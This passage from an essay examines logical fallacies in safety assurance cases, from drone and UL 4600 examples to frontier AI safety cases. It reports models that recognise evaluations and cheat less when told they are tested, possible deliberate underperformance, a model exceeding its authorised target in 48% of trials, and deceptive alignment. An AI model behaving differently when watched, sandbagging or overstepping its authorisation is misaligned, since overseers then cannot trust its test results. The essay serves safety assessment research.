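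Language models can work directly on the prose. Graydon's objection that computers process an argument's form and not its real-world meaning applies much less to them, because they can tell the two meanings of "bank" apart. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues discuss two studies from 2024, one of them their own, that used language models to look for weaknesses in assurance cases (*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, 2025). They describe the results as promising but limited, because the studies covered only some types of weakness, the models sometimes made things up, and people still had to check the output. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these limits may be out of date. Researchers could check by counting the real flaws a current model finds and the false ones it reports, much as Greenwell and colleagues planned to do with human reviewers.

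### Fallacies among other defeaters

A safety argument can fail even when its reasoning is good. A defeater is any doubt or fact that would weaken or overturn a claim in an assurance case, and a fallacy is one kind. Gohar and colleagues searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 to classify defeaters. Many papers included parts of assurance cases but didn't mention any defeaters. The final sample was six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two team members sorted the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories. The table gives the team's examples, reworded.

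| Category | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The argument is that the drone is safe because it has a high-resolution camera |
| Contextual | The battery comes loose during the flight |
| Evidence validity | The tests for maximum wind speed left out turbulent winds |
| Requirements engineering | The diagnostics do not cover the communications system |
| Structural | The transmitter has no backup |
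| Adversarial | Somebody jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

The loose battery is a fact about the drone, and a reviewer who checked only the reasoning might miss it. Other examples are harder to separate from fallacies. Wind tests without turbulence would count as an "unrepresentative sample" on the 2006 list, and an ambiguous requirement is "ambiguity". Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap.

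Gohar and colleagues credit the 2006 paper with dividing fallacies into relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, but that division is Damer's, and the 2006 paper rejected it. Their list has 18 fallacies rather than 33, and it includes two that the 2006 paper left out, hasty inductive generalisation and drawing the wrong conclusion. The same 18 appear in a paper by Yuan and colleagues, who cite a 2005 conference paper by Greenwell, Holloway and Knight with the same title as the 2006 paper. Gohar and colleagues therefore probably took their list from a 2005 version of the taxonomy, directly or at second hand, and cited the wrong version.

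Because of this mix-up, readers who rely on the 2025 taxonomy get the headings that Greenwell and colleagues found unhelpful for reviewers, and they miss entries such as "oversimplification", which covers models that nobody has compared with the real system.

At least one of the new examples is also wrong. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. The gambler's fallacy would be to think that a crash is "due" after so many good flights. A hundred good flights are evidence of reliability but far too few to support a strong safety claim, so the fault is an insufficient sample. A reviewer who followed the example might dismiss the flight record when they should ask for more flights.

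Gohar and colleagues tried out their taxonomy on an assurance case they were developing for a system that decides whether a drone may fly. Like Greenwell and colleagues, they left tests with other users for later.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards organisation, published the first edition in April 2020. UL's *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) is a free public draft that is almost identical to the first edition. UL revised the requirements for safety cases in the second edition, published in March 2022, so the draft is not a reliable guide to the current wording. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition in March 2023. The American National Standards Institute's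 shop still lists that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

The standard calls for a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard leaves the developer to define "safe". A vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the *safety case*". This lets developers set a demanding target that suits their vehicle, but it also lets them define safety circularly, for example by treating whatever risk remains after the planned tests as acceptable. Reviewers should therefore examine the definition of "safe" before the evidence.

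The standard guards better against fallacious composition. It bases acceptability on the vehicle's overall risk and highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. If a vehicle had 200 hazards and each caused one fatal crash per billion miles, each might look negligible alone, but together they would cause one every five million miles. Adding up risks doesn't account for hazards that make one another worse, so the developer still has to look for interactions.

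Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", or topics for the developer to consider. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* lists four grades of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told the magazine, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The prompts are meant to keep developers from overlooking something. They work against two fallacies on the 2006 list, omission of key evidence and arguing from ignorance, because a claim to have found every hazard is more credible after a wider search. A prompt about rain would have exposed the gap in the shuttle's track tests, even if the reviewer did not know about the fallacy of unrepresentative samples.

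Prompts about subject matter will not catch every bad inference. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, and his coauthors Kane and Black describe faulty arguments for autonomous vehicles. One pitfall, which also appears online in *Pitfall* (2019), is to treat compliance with an inappropriate standard as evidence that a vehicle is safe. Developers sometimes cite their use of AUTOSAR, a common software framework for cars, as a sign that their software is safe, although using it has "essentially no predictive power with respect to system safety". On the 2006 list, this is an appeal to common practice. It is unconfirmed whether UL 4600 cites that list, either as a requirement or as a reference.

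It matters who looks for such errors. Koopman explains in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, that the standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. This assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The detailed technical assessment draws on the development team's expertise.

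The flight-crew training argument from the vertical separation case could easily pass an audit of that kind. All four of its premises were present, but three had no bearing on whether the training was valid. The development team knows enough to spot the problem but also has the most reason to believe its own argument. Outsiders may never be able to look for it, because developers do not have to publish their safety cases, and the assessment report describes how far a case conforms to the standard without revealing its contents.

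## Fallacies in safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed writing safety cases for such models, followed by Marie Buhl and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on these safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists thirteen documents of this kind and notes that none of the research among them has been formally peer reviewed.

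When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on test results, risks and safeguards. The card contains much of the evidence a safety case would need, but readers mostly have to put the argument together themselves.

Two works on frontier AI cover ground close to that of the 2006 taxonomy but don't cite it. One is the paper by Feakins and colleagues. The other, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), has its own fallacy checklist. Both cite a paper on quantifying confidence by Graydon and Michael Holloway, one of the taxonomy's authors.

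### A checklist for an inability argument

An inability argument is a claim that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Barrett and colleagues studied one about cyber misuse, using a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues. The top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It is supported by the claims that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

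The checklist has 19 entries, four of them under the heading "Fallacious Reasoning": invalidity, circularity, equivocation and the planning fallacy. Circularity and equivocation are also on the 2006 list. The planning fallacy is a tendency to underestimate how long a job will take, so it seems out of place here. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a team that doubles its estimate of the time needed to validate a scoring rule.

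Greenwell and colleagues left formal faults such as invalidity out of their 2006 list, but adding an ordinary missing premise often repairs an invalid argument. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical example, a developer promises to detect any novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring finds the attack, the developer revises the safety case, and an emergency protocol shuts the model down. Each stage could meet its own deadline, but the whole process could still take ten days if people wait between stages. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a claim that the stages follow one another without delay. A reviewer using the 2006 list could find the same gap under "omission of key evidence".

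Their example of circularity is an inability claim supported by an evaluation whose designers had assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question. Suppose the designers believe that no model can carry out a long attack, so they give each model ten minutes and no hacking tools. The models fail, and the safety case cites the failures as evidence that they can't carry out such an attack. No box in the argument repeats the conclusion, so a program that looked for loops in the diagram would miss the circularity. To find it, a reviewer has to read how the designers built the test.

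The equivocation example concerns "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker. The word has a "more stringent meaning" in the higher claims than in those supporting them. For example, the higher claim might mean that the model gives attackers no useful help at all, while the supporting tests show only that beginners completed no more attacks with the model than without it. A model that halved a skilled attacker's working time would pass those tests, even though the higher claim would be false.

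The example is ambiguous, because a stricter sense of "uplift" could also mean only a large amount of help. The argument would then hold, since a model that gives no help at all also gives no large amount. The fault arises only when the higher claim rules out more than the evidence does. Barrett and colleagues say they sometimes had trouble working out what words in the template meant.

Reviewers could find other faults from the 2006 list in the same example. The evidence that a shutdown would be quick is a successful test of the emergency protocol, but executives may not follow the protocol when a shutdown would cost the company money. Barrett and colleagues record this as a defeater, and under the 2006 list the test would count as an unrepresentative sample. Another step is the inference that AI-enabled attacks will cause limited damage because past novel attacks did, which may be an unjustified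 comparison.

### A danger threshold not reached

The next three applications of the 2006 list are original: neither OpenAI nor the researchers whose evidence they use makes them.

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities by threshold, with High below Critical. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of three new models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. On its own, this statement could be an argument from ignorance. It becomes a good argument if OpenAI tested thoroughly, using methods that would have revealed the ability. The three negative results can't show that the testing was good enough, because a badly built test would also produce them.

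The November results, in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), cover two models, Astra and Sol. According to passages quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol did not. If both models took the same tests, those tests can detect the ability, and Sol's failure to reach the threshold is more informative than the July results. A safety case would also need to include how far short Sol fell and how hard the testers tried to get its best performance.

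OpenAI placed both models at High but not Critical for biological and chemical risks. An outside group, SecureBio, did part of the search. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. One of the variants it tested had no biological safeguards, which is important because testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct jump in ability.

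Other parts of the search were small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. The test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model had probably not seen the answers, since they were unpublished, but 21 results can't rule out much, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved the Critical grade but was not confident, partly because a model might deliberately do badly. The argument would be stronger with evidence that the tests detect the ability in a system known to have it, and that extra training to draw out the ability did not change the result.

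OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of an earlier model, called it "our most aligned model", partly because it never went beyond its authorised target in an alignment test. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond its target 48% of the time. OpenAI cautioned about the general problem in a change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated six days after the card came out: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The number of trials matters too, as it did for the shuttle bus's track tests.

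### Tests that the model recognises

According to the same change log, readers should consider the results alongside findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test. The trade publication Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's list of highlights from the card.

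If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a safety case that infers its behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests relies on an unrepresentative sample. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested "has already influenced the results" of alignment evaluations that rely on behaviour.

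A small experiment on another company's model suggests how large the effect can be. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that it was not supposed to take. The model took it in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when a line at the start said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

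Someone who had seen only the second result for Fable 5.2 would have underestimated its cheating rate by a factor of almost five. But peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it "very tentative". Even the 34% figure may not match real use, because a model can suspect it is being tested without being told.

Mowshowitz argues that if a newer model gets similar alignment scores on tests that have become more misleading, its developer's position has worsened. This may be an overstatement, because a model could mention more often that it suspects a test without suspecting tests more often. But if the model does recognise the test more often, the same score is weaker evidence of alignment.

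A developer could repair the argument by adding evidence from real work. OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally, and a reviewed sample of that work would resemble ordinary use more closely than an artificial test does. Paired tests like peralice's would also help by showing how much difference a cue makes.

### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Most alignment tests involve one AI agent working for one user, so a team of agents may be unsafe even if every agent in it has passed them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over from single agents to teams, using five Anthropic models. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

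In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Reaching 95% required treating at least 27 of the 100 patients, and even if the rest were discharged, the average would be about $1,445. The results therefore show which goal the agents gave up.

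The teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's when the model was Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most five for the other two models. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished system for harm and more likely to ignore or explain away any harm they noticed. The researchers point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible.

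This is fallacious composition, but adding the premise from Yuan and Kelly's template that the parts have no hazardous interactions might not repair the argument. Eight pieces of code can work together without hazardous interactions and still send septic patients home. The safety case also needs evidence that somebody is responsible for the whole and has the authority to change it. On the sepsis task, teams reliably returned to the single agent's range only when they had both a written safety specification and one agent empowered to fix anything. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably bring them back to that range.

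The developer would then have to test the actual team on the job it will do. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that an operator can't forecast how a team will behave from tests of single agents, and that a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on the next.

### Developers arguing for their own systems

Greenwell and colleagues assumed that people write safety arguments in good faith. Barrett and colleagues are less trusting and call the construction of a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning", because a developer may be trying to show that a system is safe when the aim should be to find out whether it is.

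This can happen without anyone lying. A team that expects its model to be harmless may choose hacking tasks that are less likely to bring out a dangerous ability, but still report the results accurately. The reviewer could object that the tasks are unrepresentative, but might not know that the team had considered and rejected better ones. The Swiss waste case similarly didn't mention any scenarios that the expert panel had rejected.

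Barrett and colleagues want challengers to look for flaws in the safety case. The team that worked on it would first hold its own critical sessions, then colleagues who had not worked on it would attack it, and finally outsiders would. The developer is like a defence lawyer and the challenger like a prosecutor, so their opposite biases should largely correct each other. The supporting evidence is thin, and the main example is a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

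An outside tester depends on the developer for access and time, unlike a prosecutor, who can usually demand evidence. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what outsiders can find with access. OpenAI gave it an early variant with the separate biological filters turned off, and the model itself rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection, not the whole system.

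Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing human judges with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played 40 kinds of expert. The panel's estimate of the chance that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure was 66%. They value the method because others can reproduce it, and on 100 general forecasting questions its probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. But 50 copies of one model are far from 50 independent opinions, so relying on their estimate could be an insufficient sample or an appeal to an improper authority on the 2006 list.

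### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object to how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. Clymer and Buhl recommended safety cases partly because industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers leave out the methods those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. In the taxonomy's terms, the recommendation would rest on an unjustified comparison.

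Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for frontier AI mainly lack the system's history. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases have concentrated on how the finished model behaves in tests before deployment. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start with the hazards and record what they did about each one, from choosing the training data to retiring the model. They also criticise details of the cyber template, which gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks but no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

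Some earlier work already answers part of this criticism. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and others discuss the whole life of a system, though briefly. A year before the criticism appeared, Barrett and colleagues had used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering, to expand the claim about novel attacks into a fuller argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, commented on the work.

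There is also good reason to rely more on tests for AI than for engines, because engineers decide what an engine will do, whereas developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. A safety case should still cover the training decisions, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the data.

Feakins and colleagues' own GSN example shows that a better method doesn't prevent every gap. The top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the argument covers only two hazards, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims). They say these are two of many. A finished safety case would need to address the other hazards or give a good argument that there are none.

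Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticised safety cases, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. They agree that a safety case written only to confirm a decision is "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise.

### False premises and unknown hazards

Even an argument with no fallacies can be weak. After Barrett and colleagues added the missing premise about delays, the argument for a seven-day shutdown was valid. They then gave each piece of evidence and each supporting assumption a made-up probability, mostly between 70% and 90%. Multiplying these probabilities gave only 17% confidence in the claim. An argument with seven independent parts would need a probability of about 99.3% for each part to reach 95% confidence.

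A reviewer could approve every inference in that argument without knowing whether the monitoring would detect all novel attacks within a day. Barrett and colleagues think it probably wouldn't, because attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited weaknesses unnoticed for long periods. Answering that question requires evidence about monitoring and attackers, which a list of fallacies can't provide.

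Unknown hazards are even harder to address. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how safety engineers usually list the hazards first and then argue that the measures against each are sufficient. But developers cannot test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The cyber template therefore relies on monitoring to detect novel attacks after release, but the monitoring may miss them. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess any remaining risk, but the likelihood and severity of an unknown attack are hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasising resilience more, so that safety depends less on predicting the attack.

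Reviewers can still challenge a claim that the list of hazards is complete, but someone also has to think of the missing hazard, and nobody thought of the one-wheel landing at Warsaw.
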